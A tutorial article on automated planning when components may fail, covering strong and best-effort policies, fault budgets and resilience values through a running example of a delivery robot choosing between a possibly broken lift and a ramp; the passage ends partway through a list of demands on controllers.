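# Planning when a component may be broken: worst-case guarantees, hedging and graceful degradation

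## What a plan relies on, and how it can fail

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner takes a description of the world, a starting point and a goal, and works out what an agent (a delivery robot, a spacecraft, a program that books flights) should do to reach the goal. The description usually includes components the agent depends on, such as a lift, a motor, a sensor or a web service, and one of them may not work when the agent carries out the plan. Planning for broken components studies how to design an agent that still reaches its goal, or at least a lesser goal worth having.

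Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel upstairs, by lift or by ramp, and cannot tell from its starting point whether the lift works. The ramp always works and takes 10 minutes. The lift is 2 minutes away and the ride takes 2 more, so the trip takes 4 minutes if the lift works. If the lift is broken, the robot finds out only when it gets there, then has to walk back for 2 minutes and take the ramp, which makes 14 minutes in all. Compared with going straight to the ramp, trying the lift first saves 6 minutes if the lift works and loses 4 if it is broken.

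### States, actions and policies

Planners describe the world as a set of states. Each state records what matters for the task, which here is where the robot and the parcel are and what the robot has learned about the lift. Actions lead from one state to another. In the simplest models each action has exactly one result, an assumption that Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) call unrealistic in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models*. If an action can have several results, the planner has to account for every state it might lead to. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, Nau's (2025) lecture slides for a later textbook, gives the example of a harbour where the action "park" can put an item in either of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area.

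In nondeterministic planning, the model lists each action's possible outcomes but gives no probabilities for them. According to Nau, this approach makes sense when the probabilities aren't available, or when the designer wants a guarantee that covers every outcome, however rare.

When an action can have several outcomes, a fixed list of steps is not enough, because the right next step depends on which outcome occurred. The agent needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. To follow a policy, the agent repeatedly observes the state and takes the action the policy prescribes, stopping when it prescribes none.

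"Situation" has to include the agent's memory. Nau gives the example of an instruction to try a door twice and then go to another door. The door looks just as closed after the second attempt as after the first, so an agent whose rule depends only on the door's appearance cannot tell when to move on. Likewise, after a wasted trip to the lift, the delivery robot is back where it stood 4 minutes earlier, and it will set off for the lift again unless it remembers what it found there.

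### Assumptions as sets of environment strategies

The policy specifies only what the agent does. Planning theorists describe the world's behaviour with an environment strategy, which is a complete rule for how the world responds to every sequence of the agent's actions, including which components fail and when. The lift always works under one environment strategy and never works under another. Under a third, it fails to come on the first call but comes on the second. The robot does not know which environment strategy it faces. But a policy and an environment strategy together determine everything that happens, so a designer can check whether each pair gets the parcel upstairs.

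This gives a precise meaning to the word "assumption". Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, define an assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies, namely those that the agent considers possible. Write Ω for that set, Γ for the courses of events that count as success, and π(σ, e) for the course of events that results when policy σ meets environment strategy e. The policy achieves the goal under the assumption if

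π(σ, e) ∈ Γ for every e in Ω.

The set must contain something. With an empty Ω there would be nothing to test a policy against, and every policy would pass.

On this definition, every planning model contains assumptions, even if its designers never wrote one down. The list of actions and their outcomes is itself an assumption, because it excludes any environment strategy that departs from the list. In one example from Aminof and colleagues, a robot that moves out of Room 1 can next be only in Room 1 or Room 4. The assumption limits the environment only while the agent respects the conditions attached to its actions. If the robot boards the lift with a load above the weight limit, the model no longer rules out any outcome.

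For the delivery robot, the choice of Ω decides what the designer can guarantee. If Ω contains only environment strategies in which the lift works, the robot can guarantee delivery in 4 minutes. Once Ω also admits a broken lift, the best guarantee is 10 minutes, by the ramp. Admitting that one failure costs 6 minutes of guaranteed time. (A designer can also keep both models, each paired with its own goal; such pairs are tiers.)

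An assumption should also be something the agent cannot make false. *Synthesis* is the automatic construction of a policy from a formal specification, and *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes how a policy can satisfy a specification by violating its assumption. If the specification reads "if the lift works, the parcel arrives within 4 minutes", a robot can satisfy it by jamming the lift doors. The definition from Aminof and colleagues rules this out, because Ω contains only environment strategies that uphold the assumption whatever the agent does. No definition can guarantee that the lift works, though. Lifts interact physically with their surroundings, and *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* advises particular scepticism about such components.

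### Weak, strong and strong-cyclic policies

Policies differ in how much they guarantee, and the usual names for the levels of guarantee are those used in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Pistore and Roveri, 2003).

A weak policy reaches the goal under at least one possible combination of action outcomes. For example, "Go to the lift and ride up" is weak because it succeeds if the lift works but has no instruction for a broken lift. Weak policies are comparatively easy to find. As *PRP Rebooted* (2023) explains, a planner can assume that the agent chooses the outcome of each action, then solve the resulting ordinary planning problem.

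A strong policy reaches the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions. Going straight to the ramp is strong. Trying the lift first is also strong, as long as the policy includes walking back and taking the ramp if the lift is broken.

These two strong policies take very different times, but the label "strong" doesn't reflect this unless the goal includes a deadline. If the parcel must arrive within 12 minutes, only the ramp policy is still strong. If it must arrive within 5, no policy is strong, and the robot can succeed only if the lift works. There is still a best-effort policy, meaning one that no other policy strictly improves on. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) restates the theorem that such a policy always exists.

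A strong-cyclic policy reaches the goal by retrying. For example, the robot presses the call button, waits, and presses again until the doors open. This works provided that no possible outcome is blocked forever, a condition called fairness. Formally, if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each of that action's listed outcomes occurs infinitely often. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021; FOND stands for "fully observable nondeterministic") describes strong planning as treating every action as adversarial and strong-cyclic planning as treating every action as fair.

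Fairness is a strong assumption to make about a lift, because retrying only helps if the failure is temporary. If the motor has burnt out, a robot following a strong-cyclic plan will keep pressing the button until its battery dies.

### Explicit and silent, transient and permanent

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) collects most of the settled vocabulary that engineers of dependable computers use for failures. A failure is an event in which a service departs from correct service, and a fault is its cause. A component's failure is a fault in whatever depends on that component, so faults and failures can form chains. For example, when a lift's motor fails, the lift has a fault, and if the lift then fails, so does any delivery that depends on it.

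For planning, two properties of a failure matter more than its physical cause. One is whether the agent gets any notice of it. An explicit failure announces itself with an error, while a silent failure returns a plausible but wrong result. (Avižienis and colleagues write "signaled" and "unsignaled"; Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, prefers "loud" and "quiet".) The other property is duration. A transient failure passes, so the agent can retry, whereas a permanent failure lasts until someone repairs the component. Everyday life supplies all four combinations:

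| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | An engaged tone on the telephone | A recorded message that the number no longer exists |
| Silent | A satnav that puts the car on a parallel road for a few seconds | A kitchen clock that runs ten minutes slow |

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built on the same grid. It tests language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call. Its explicit transient failures include the web error 503, "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and its explicit permanent ones include 410, "Tool Permanently Removed". The paper's example of a silent failure is a shop's stock count that comes back negative because an inventory update ran late. An attentive agent could catch that error, since stock can't be negative. Kraishan describes a failure that is harder to detect,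 in which a cache returns an out-of-date value of the right type, so nothing in the value's form shows that it is wrong.

The grid is useful because each property requires a different response. The agent can overcome a transient failure by retrying, but after a permanent one it must find another route or, if none exists, stop and say so. If the failure is silent, the agent must first notice that something is wrong.

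The agent often cannot tell which kind of fault it faces. If a lift does not come after one call, for example, it may be busy or broken. Transient faults also vary in length. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a study of silent tool faults, used the ToolMaze setting in which only the first call to a tool returns a wrong result, and extended the fault to the first two calls in a further test. An agent that repeats every call once and trusts the second answer will get a correct result if the fault lasts one call, but will accept a wrong one if it lasts two.

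The broken lift in the running example is an explicit failure, because the robot discovers it on arrival. It is also permanent for this delivery, because nobody will repair the lift within the 15 minutes that matter. The failure would be silent if the doors opened on the first floor while the display read 2. The robot would then leave the parcel outside the wrong office and report success.

### Failures outside the model

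All of this applies to failures that somebody thought of. An unmodelled failure is one that the planning model does not list as a possible outcome. For example, in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023), a café robot's "pick item" action has exactly two outcomes: the robot ends up holding the item, or its battery is flat. A planner must account for the flat battery, which the designer foresaw, but it will make no provision for a cup slipping out of the gripper because the model does not include that outcome.

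A strong policy guarantees success only for the listed outcomes, so it offers no protection against an outcome missing from the list. Avižienis and colleagues describe this shortfall as a lack of fault assumption coverage and trace it to two sources. A component may fail in a way the designer did not assume, as when the lift stops between floors with the robot inside. Or several components may fail together when the designer assumed they would fail independently. The ramp in the example is assumed never to fail, but in a real building the power cut that stops the lift might also lock the automatic door at the foot of the ramp.

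The standard textbook, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), warns that the model may not be perfect. The book's simplest procedure for running a plan checks before each step whether the observed state meets the conditions for the next action, and returns "failure" if it does not. That check would catch a broken lift, but it could miss a parcel that fell off in the corridor if no remaining action requires the robot to be holding it. The book therefore includes an optional extra line that tests at the end whether the goal has been reached.

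### The bet on the lift

How much a plan relies on a component depends on what the plan provides for if the component fails. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. The less a system does to tolerate another system's failures, they argue, the more it trusts that system, and this trust may be "unthinking or unwilling". A robot whose policy doesn't include a ramp as an alternative to the lift trusts the lift completely, whether or not its designer considered that the lift could fail.

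In the 1990s, Pimentel and Brem's *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* defined robustness as a measure of a plan's capacity for "graceful degradation", meaning how well the plan performs when one or more of its actions fail. In the strict sense, a plan degrades gracefully if it loses only as much performance as the failure makes unavoidable. When the lift is broken, the trip takes at least 10 minutes. The ramp policy takes exactly that long, and the lift-first policy takes 4 minutes longer. But on every day that the lift works, the ramp policy takes 6 minutes longer than necessary.

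Pimentel and Brem found a similar tradeoff in a simulated task of stacking slippery blocks. Over 10,000 runs each, the more cautious of two plans scored slightly less on average (31.50 against 32.06) but varied considerably less (a standard deviation of 6.82 against 9.67). Caution may lower the delivery robot's average performance by more than this, so the designer has to decide when the robot should plan for a broken lift and when it should rely on the lift working.

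## Guaranteeing the goal against a stated number of failures

To make the robot plan for a broken lift, a designer can ask for a strong policy, one that gets the parcel upstairs whatever the lift does. A planner can find such a policy, or show that none exists, by working backwards from the goal.

### Working backwards

The planner starts with the set of goal states. It then looks for states outside the set where some action leads only to states inside it. It adds those states, records the action for each, and repeats. If the starting state joins the set, the recorded actions form a strong policy. If a round adds nothing and the starting state is still outside, no strong policy exists.

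Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, write the test in symbols. Let C be the set found so far and NEXT(s, a) the set of states that action a can lead to from state s. The planner adds s if some action available there satisfies

NEXT(s, a) ⊆ C.

If the test asks for only one outcome in C, the same procedure finds weak policies instead.

For a delivery with a deadline, the state has to include the minutes left as well as the robot's position and what it has found out about the lift. The goal states are those in which the parcel is upstairs with zero or more minutes left. Working backwards from there gives the following requirements:

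| Round | Where the robot is | Action | Minutes it must have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the lift, which works | Ride up | 2 |
| 1 | At the start | Take the ramp | 10 |
| 2 | At the lift, which is broken | Walk back | 12 |
| 3 | At the start | Go to the lift | 14 |

The last row has to cover both a working lift and a broken one. The robot takes 2 minutes to walk to the lift, then needs 2 more if the lift works or 12 if it is broken, so it must set out with at least 14 minutes.

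With a 12-minute deadline, the robot would reach the lift with 10 minutes left. That is plenty if the lift works but 2 minutes too few if it doesn't, so only the ramp route is guaranteed to meet the deadline. With a 15-minute deadline, the robot would reach the lift with 13 minutes left, and both routes would be guaranteed.

Even at 15 minutes, a standard planner would return only the ramp, because the starting state joins the set in round 1 and the search stops there. As Jensen and colleagues explain, this kind of search finds the strong policy with the fewest actions in the worst case. It ignores how much time the lift would save when it works.

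The procedure is simple, but 30 yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion possible states. Jensen and colleagues dealt with this by using binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure that lets a planner add a large set of states in one operation. The worst case is still hard. Domshlak (2013), in a later paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, notes that deciding whether a strong policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

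### Fault budgets

A more basic difficulty is that nearly every real action can fail. If the lift, the ramp and the robot's wheels can each fail at every attempt, then in the worst case they always do, and no policy gets the parcel upstairs. But failures are usually rare, and actions otherwise have one predictable result. Jensen and colleagues therefore proposed plans that survive up to a fixed number of failures, called the fault budget, k. Their example is a two-engined aircraft, which can recover from the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

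Their method turns the budget into ordinary strong planning. Each action has one intended result and a list of failure results. The planner adds a counter f to the state, starting at 0, and applies two rules:

- An action that succeeds leads from (s, f) to (s′, f), where s′ is the intended result.
- While f < k, the action may also fail and lead to (s″, f + 1), where s″ is any of its failure results.

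Once the counter reaches k, actions can only succeed. A strong policy for this enlarged problem reaches the goal on every run with at most k failures, and the planner can find it with the backward search described above.

The guarantee a budget gives depends on how the designer describes a failure. Suppose the lift sometimes misses a call, each missed call delays the robot by 1 minute, and k is 3. In the worst case the robot walks for 2 minutes, loses 3 to missed calls and rides for 2. It arrives after 7 minutes, so under an 8-minute deadline calling repeatedly is a strong policy and taking the ramp is not. But if the motor has burnt out, the fourth call fails too, and the plan has no instruction for that. To cover a burnt-out motor, the designer has to list a failure result in which the lift stays broken. Then, even with a budget of one failure, no plan can guarantee that the robot arrives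 in under 10 minutes.

The number of failures to plan for, k, can be chosen from the actions' failure rates. If a plan has 20 actions and each fails independently 1% of the time, at least one fails on about 18% of runs, at least two on 1.7% and at least three on 0.1%. A plan that tolerates two failures would therefore cover about 999 runs in 1,000. After k failures, the agent can also replan from its current state. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* combined a bounded number of faults with continual replanning and found that performance could stay close to optimal even when the number of faults exceeded the bound.

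Permanent breakdowns make the search harder because they can leave the system far from where it would be if the action had succeeded. To tolerate one failure, Jensen and colleagues therefore built two linked plans, a main plan for use before any failure and a recovery plan for use after one. Their algorithm adds an action to the main plan only if the recovery plan already covers every way that action could fail. The algorithm was about twice as fast as the general method on three test domains, including a model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, but it does not always find the shortest plan. In one small example, its plan takes 4 steps in the worst case when 3 would be enough.

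Another test used a model of a Belgian steel plant in which a failed machine stays broken. Only one of the four algorithms performed well. It used an estimate of distance to steer the main plan towards the starting state, and kept only the parts of the recovery plan that the main plan needed.

### What a budget costs to compute

Domshlak showed that a fault budget can make planning easier in theory, as well as possible more often. If each action has only one intended result, deciding whether a plan exists for a budget of k failures is in PSPACE, the same worst-case class as planning without failures. Only one course of events has no failures, so a procedure can follow it and, at each point where something could fail, check the resulting branch with a smaller budget. At most k of these checks are open at once, so the procedure needs little memory. If k is constant and the length of every run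 is polynomial in the size of the problem description, the problem is in NP.

The advantage disappears if actions can have two intended results, such as checking whether a door is open, where neither answer is a failure. Domshlak proved that this version of the problem is as hard as general strong planning.

Domshlak also found a way to solve the problem by translating it for a classical planner, which assumes that every action succeeds. The translation keeps k + 1 copies of the facts about the world, one for each number of failures so far, from 0 to k. When an action might fail, the translation updates the current copy as if the action had succeeded and writes the result of failure into the next copy. The planner must then reach the goal from that next copy before it returns to the earlier one.

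With a budget of one failure and enough time, the lift-first policy becomes a single list of steps: go to the lift, ride up, walk back, take the ramp, close the failure copy, close the main copy. Walking back can follow riding up because the two steps belong to different copies. The robot walks back in the failure copy, while in the main copy it is already upstairs.

To test the translation, Domshlak generated 30 tasks in which a robot crosses a grid, may get a flat tyre on some edges and can pick up spares on the way. Only one of the tasks had a strong plan. With a budget of one failure, a classical planner given the translated tasks either found a plan or proved that none existed for each of the 30 tasks within 10 minutes. A planner for nondeterministic problems, working directly on the version with the counter, did so for 8.

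A smaller example from the same paper shows how the robot's plan changes as the budget grows. The robot has no spare tyre at first, but it can pick one up at each of two places near the start. With a budget of zero, it drives straight to its destination. With a budget of one, it stops on the way to pick up a spare. With a budget of two, it first detours for the other spare on every trip, including those with no punctures.

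Domshlak proved that the robot doesn't need to remember how many failures it has had, provided every action has an intended result. An action that is safe in some state with two failures still to come is also safe there with one, so the robot can use the more cautious choice each time, and its policy can depend on the state alone.

### Plans that can always be repaired

A full policy includes an instruction for every failure it covers. Many robots instead follow a simple list of actions and look for a new plan when something goes wrong. This works only if some plan can still reach the goal at that point. To address this, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, search for lists of actions that the agent can always repair.

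They assume that a failed action leaves the world as it was and that the agent may not try it again. A state is then k-resilient if the agent can still reach the goal from it after up to k failures. The definition is recursive. Every state from which some plan reaches the goal is 0-resilient, and every goal state is k-resilient for all k. Any other state is k-resilient if it has an action a such that

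- a leads, if it succeeds, to another k-resilient state, and
- the state is still (k − 1)-resilient after a is removed from the list of available actions.

A k-resilient plan passes only through k-resilient states. This definition lets any action fail, including the trip up the ramp, which the running example otherwise assumes is safe. With no deadline, the delivery robot's starting state is 1-resilient, since the robot can use either route up if the other fails. It is not 2-resilient, because the building has only two routes up.

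The paper's example is a map with seven places, A to G, joined by roads, railways and flights. One route from A to G goes by car to B, then by train through F. The train is the only way out of F towards G, so a single failure can strand the traveller. The route through B and D survives two failures, because D has a road and a railway to G, and if both fail, the traveller can take a road to F.

Their algorithm, RESPLAN, asks a classical planner for a plan and then checks each state along it, starting near the goal. If a state isn't resilient enough, the algorithm looks for a plan that avoids it. On 136 tasks, RESPLAN found plans for 85 with a budget of one failure. The better of two general nondeterministic planners, working on translated versions of the tasks, found plans for 19. RESPLAN had no such lead in proving that no plan exists. They suggest that it can spend most of its time on the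 end of a plan whose beginning later turns out to be unusable.

### Events that happen without the agent

In the models so far, something can go wrong only when the agent acts, but a lift can break down while the robot is walking towards it, and a caretaker can lock a door at any time. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) studies plans that survive such events. Its model lets "nature" cause any finite sequence of listed events after each of the agent's actions, with no fault budget.

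A robust plan is a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal whatever nature does. The agent can carry it out without observing anything, which is useful underwater, the setting of one of the paper's main examples. To check the plan, the planner works out which facts nature could have changed by each step. It may use an action only if the action depends on none of those facts.

If nature can break the lift, the only robust plan is to take the ramp, however late the deadline. With 15 minutes available, trying the lift first is a strong policy, but it requires the robot to look at the lift and choose its next step accordingly. A robust plan is a fixed list of steps, so it doesn't allow this.

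Chrpa and Karpas check whether nature could change a given fact by treating the question as another planning problem, with nature's events as extra actions and a change in that fact as the goal. Each check is PSPACE-complete. Their earlier method avoided this complexity with an approximation in which events never use anything up. The approximation was safe but sometimes too pessimistic.

In one example, an underwater vehicle has to cross a shipping lane, and a ship there has fuel for at most three moves. The ship cannot reach the far end of the lane with that much fuel, so the vehicle can cross there safely. The earlier method did not account for the fuel limit, so it reported that no safe crossing existed.

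The same thing happened in tests on 12 tasks where fuel or a dog's leash limited what nature could do. Nine of the tasks had robust plans, and both new methods found them, but the earlier method reported that none of the 12 had one. The new methods were slower. On the largest leash task they needed about three minutes, while the earlier method returned its wrong answer in about a quarter of a second.

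### Surviving as many disturbances as possible

A designer using a fault budget has to choose k in advance. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, instead looked for the controller that survives as many disturbances as possible. They covered safety goals, where the system must never enter a bad state. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the work to a much wider range of goals.

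Both papers describe control as a game between the controller and its environment, which chooses the ordinary outcomes and tries to make the controller fail. The model also lists disturbances, each of which can override the controller's move and send the system somewhere else. These disturbances are called "unmodelled" because the model contains no assumption about when or how often they happen, though it does list where each can lead.

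Each state then gets a resilience value:

| Value | Guarantee from that state |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the environment can prevent success without any disturbance |
| k = 1, 2, 3, … | Success with up to k − 1 disturbances, but not with k |
| ω | Success with any finite number of disturbances |
| ω + 1 | Success even with infinitely many disturbances |

A value of 1 is the ordinary guarantee of a strong policy, with no protection against disturbances, and a value of 3 means the controller can tolerate two disturbances.

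The calculation starts from the states with value 0 and alternates between two updates. One gives a state v a value of at most r + 1 if a disturbance can take the system from v to a state with value r. The other gives v a value of at most r if the environment can force the system from v into a state with value r, or if the controller must pass through such a state to succeed. The values stop changing after at most twice as many rounds as there are states. States that still have no value get ω or ω + 1, depending on whether the controller would still win if the environment could cause disturbances at will.

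For the delivery robot, suppose a broken lift is an ordinary outcome and the disturbances are delays, each of which takes 2 minutes and leaves the robot where it was. From its starting position, the robot cannot guarantee delivery with fewer than 10 minutes left, so the value is 0. With 10 or 11 minutes, one delay would leave it too little time, so the value is 1. With 12 or 13 minutes the value is 2, and with 14 or 15 it is 3.

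These values come from taking the ramp. With 15 minutes available, a robot that takes the ramp can still reach the goal after two delays. The lift-first policy cannot tolerate any, because a robot at a broken lift has 13 minutes left and needs 12, and one delay would leave it only 11. Both policies are strong at 15 minutes, but the ramp's higher resilience value is a reason to prefer it.

If the controller follows an optimally resilient policy, ordinary moves never lower the value and each disturbance lowers a finite value by at most 1. A designer can therefore tell from the current state's value how many more disturbances the system is sure to survive. Neider and colleagues showed that the number of times the computation must run an ordinary game solver grows at most in proportion to the number of states.

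Goals other than safety are harder because the controller sometimes has to take a risk. A controller that only has to avoid bad states can stay away from places where a disturbance would do harm, but a robot that has to deliver a parcel must eventually leave the start, even if every route out is risky.

Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, apply the idea to models with probabilities. They define a policy's breaking point as the smallest number of disturbances, counted either in the worst case or on average, that pushes its chance of success below a required level. In one of their examples, the policy must keep its chance of success above 40%. Breaking it takes two disturbances, but an opponent that decides at random whether to cause the second needs only 1.1 on average.

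### Where the guarantees run out

The most visible problem is that there may be no plan that tolerates the chosen number of failures. Domshlak's example has two spare tyres, so no plan can tolerate three punctures. All three could happen before the robot gets anywhere. When Jensen and colleagues modelled Deep Space One, they could include only two of the four original errors, because the spacecraft's electrical system had too little redundancy. On 106 tasks from planning competitions, RESPLAN found 56 plans that tolerate one failure, 12 that tolerate two and none that tolerate three or four. On 30 purpose-built tasks with more spare vehicles and equipment, it found 21 plans that tolerate three failures and 9 that tolerate four.

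A proof that no plan exists is useful because it shows the designer that the system needs another spare part or a smaller failure budget. Planners often run out of time instead, which leaves open whether a plan exists. In the RESPLAN tests with a budget of four failures, no planner proved more than 15 of the 106 competition tasks unsolvable, and most of the rest remained undecided.

A larger budget doesn't help against an unmodelled failure. Even a plan with a budget of three has no instruction for a lift that sticks between floors with the robot inside, although that is only one failure. RESPLAN assumes that a failed action changes nothing, which would be wrong here. Resilience values have the same limit because they count only disturbances whose resulting states are in the model.

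Silent failures cause a related problem, because all these methods except the fixed lists of Chrpa and Karpas assume that the agent sees which state it is in after each action. Neider and colleagues' controller, for instance, can detect a disturbance by comparing its current state with the intended one. If the lift's display reads 2 on the first floor, the two appear to match, and the robot never starts the recovery in its plan.

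The calculation is most misleading when a single cause breaks several parts. In the 20-action example, a budget of two failures seemed to leave a risk of 1 run in 1,000. If a power cut disables three components together on 1 run in 200, the budget is too small at least five times as often as calculated. Raising it to three would help only if the agent could still reach the goal without those three components.

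A better remedy is to count each cause as one failure, however many components it breaks. In Jensen and colleagues' model a failure can lead to any state, so the designer can treat a power cut as one failure that both stops the lift and locks the door to the ramp. The delivery robot then has no strong policy even for a budget of one failure. A door that opens by hand would restore the guarantee, but a second lift on the same power supply would not.

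## Doing as well as possible when success cannot be guaranteed

Suppose the parcel has to be upstairs within 9 minutes. The ramp takes 10, so a robot that takes it is always late. A robot that goes to the lift succeeds in 4 minutes if the lift works and fails if it is broken. No policy guarantees delivery, so a planner that searches backwards for a strong policy returns nothing, even though going to the lift is clearly better than taking the ramp because it sometimes succeeds.

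### Comparing policies by where they succeed

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, give this reasoning a precise form. With Ω, Γ and π(σ, e) as before (the possible environment strategies, the successful courses of events, and what happens when σ meets e), policy σ₁ dominates policy σ₂ if, for every e in Ω,

π(σ₂, e) ∈ Γ implies π(σ₁, e) ∈ Γ.

In words, σ₁ succeeds against every environment strategy that σ₂ succeeds against. It strictly dominates σ₂ if it also succeeds against at least one that defeats σ₂. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The idea comes from game theory, where such a policy is usually called "admissible".

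For the delivery robot, the comparison depends on the deadline:

| Deadline | Ramp succeeds | Lift first succeeds | Best-effort choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Never | Never | Either |
| 9 minutes | Never | If the lift works | Lift first |
| 12 minutes | Always | If the lift works | Ramp |
| 15 minutes | Always | Always | Either |

None of these comparisons needs a probability. Under a 9-minute deadline, the robot should try the lift even if it works only one day in a hundred.

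A strong policy succeeds against everything in Ω, so it dominates every other policy and strictly dominates any that is not strong. Whenever a strong policy exists, the best-effort policies are therefore exactly the strong ones, and a designer who asks for a best-effort policy gives up no guarantee.

### Why a best-effort policy always exists

An agent with memory has infinitely many policies to choose from, so it isn't obvious that one of them must be undominated. Suppose the building has a lift but no ramp, the lift sometimes misses a call, and there is no deadline. A robot could press the button once and give up, or press it up to twice, or up to three times, and so on. Each of these policies strictly dominates the one before, because the lift might respond only to the extra call, so no policy in the sequence is best-effort. But the limit of the sequence, which is to keep pressing, dominates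 them all.

The general proof also takes a limit. It gives each history, meaning a record of everything that has happened so far, one of three values:

- **Winning:** some policy guarantees success from here.
- **Pending:** no policy guarantees success, but success is still possible.
- **Losing:** success is no longer possible.

A policy is best-effort exactly when, after every history that can arise under it, it achieves the best value available there. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) uses this test to construct a best-effort policy by repeated repair. The construction starts with any policy and looks for a history after which the policy does worse than it could. It replaces the policy from that history onwards with one that achieves the best value, then repeats the search. The repairs converge to a policy with no such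 history.

### Strong where possible, weak otherwise

The three values also show how to compute a best-effort policy. Let T be the set of states from which a strong policy exists, and W the set from which a weak one exists. The planner finds one policy that is strong from every state in T and another that is weak from every state in W. In each state, the agent then

- follows the strong policy if the state is in T,
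- follows the weak policy if the state is in W but not in T, and
- takes any available action otherwise.

The robot starts with 9 minutes left. It is in W but not in T, so it follows the weak policy and goes to the lift, arriving with 7 minutes left. If the lift works, the robot is now in T, and it rides up. If the lift is broken, the robot needs 12 minutes and has only 7, so it is in neither set and may do anything.

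De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the construction with a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person at the same workbench also moves blocks. The person can always take the arch apart, so the robot has no strong policy. In the run they describe, the robot places two blocks and the person adds a third. The robot then skips a turn, and the person removes a block. The robot puts it back, the person helps again, and the robot finishes the arch.

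The skipped turn is consistent with best effort, because the arch was still possible afterwards. Similarly, the delivery robot could circle the lobby for 5 minutes before setting off, since it would still arrive on the ninth minute if the lift worked. A best-effort policy keeps success possible for as long as it can, but it may take longer than necessary.

Finding a best-effort policy is no harder, in complexity terms, than ordinary synthesis, which returns nothing when no guarantee exists. Designers often write goals in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, such as "collect the parcel before going upstairs, and never block the fire door". Aminof and colleagues proved that finding a best-effort policy for such goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, as ordinary synthesis is. This means that the worst-case running time is an exponential of an exponential in the length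 of the formulas. An earlier general approach gave a bound of four nested exponentials.

The two problems cost the same because they share their most expensive step, which is to turn the formulas into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress towards the goal. Ordinary synthesis then solves one game on the automaton. Best-effort synthesis solves three:

1. Where can the agent guarantee the goal, provided the assumption holds?
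2. Where can the environment still uphold the assumption?
3. Within that second region, where can the assumption and the goal both come true?

The first game supplies the strong part of the policy and the third supplies the weak part.

In planning, the model of the world is usually much larger than the goal. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that the problem's complexity is doubly exponential only in the size of the goal. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the model, the same as strong planning.

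### Planners that compute best-effort policies

De Giacomo and colleagues built a planner, BeSyftP, that keeps the model separate from the goal. On tasks with a single block, BeSyftP handled 1,000 locations, while the general method, which translates the whole model into temporal logic, handled up to 6. BeSyftP took only 10–15% longer than a version that looked for weak policies alone.

*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a faster planner for goals that consist of reaching a certain kind of state. In the standard planning format, actions and goals can require facts to be true but never false, so an extra true fact never prevents success. If the robot can succeed when it is at the lift and the lift works, it can also succeed when the corridor light is on as well. FONDANT therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts from which the agent can succeed. These sets form an antichain,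 which means that none of them contains another.

FONDANT works backwards from the goal. For each set of facts x that it adds, it records an instruction ⟨x, a, r⟩, where a is an action and r is a rank that increases as the search moves away from the goal. To act, the agent finds the instructions whose facts all hold in the current state and follows the one with the lowest rank. In the strong version, every outcome of that action leads to a state with a lower rank, so the agent must eventually reach the goal. The weak version requires only that at least one outcome lead to a lower-ranked state. FONDANT computes the strong version first and tries the weak one only if the strong one does not cover the starting state. It also discards sets of facts that can never be true together, such as the robot being in two places at once.

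The tests used 47 tasks that De Giacomo and colleagues had published with BeSyftP, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per task. FONDANT answered 46 and BeSyftP answered 34. On the 34 tasks that both answered, their answers matched, and FONDANT averaged 0.30 seconds against 75.0 for BeSyftP. BeSyftP was faster on seven small tasks, at 0.06 seconds against 0.24. BeSyftP accepts temporal-logic goals, so some of FONDANT's advantage may come from solving a narrower problem.

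Of the 46 tasks that FONDANT answered, 36 had a strong policy, 8 had only a weak one and 2 had neither. A best-effort planner therefore had an advantage over a strong planner in only 8 of these tasks. FONDANT is also useful for strong planning. In a second collection, it solved all 213 tasks that had strong policies, while two established planners solved 204 and 162.

### Four demands on a controller

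Doing well against a specification is useful only if the specification rewards the right behaviour. The robot that jams the lift doors satisfies its specification by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the team.

*Coverability* (2018) gives a small example in which a program prints letters and its environment replies with numbers. The environment must reply 2 whenever the program prints *a*, and it must reply 1 at some point. If the environment follows both rules, the program must print *b* infinitely often. A program that prints only *a* forces the environment to reply 2 forever. The environment then can't reply 1, so it breaks its second rule, and the program no longer has to print *b*.

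*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* sets out four demands that a good controller should meet:

- **Be correct.** Achieve the goal whenever the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy.** Achieve the goal as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
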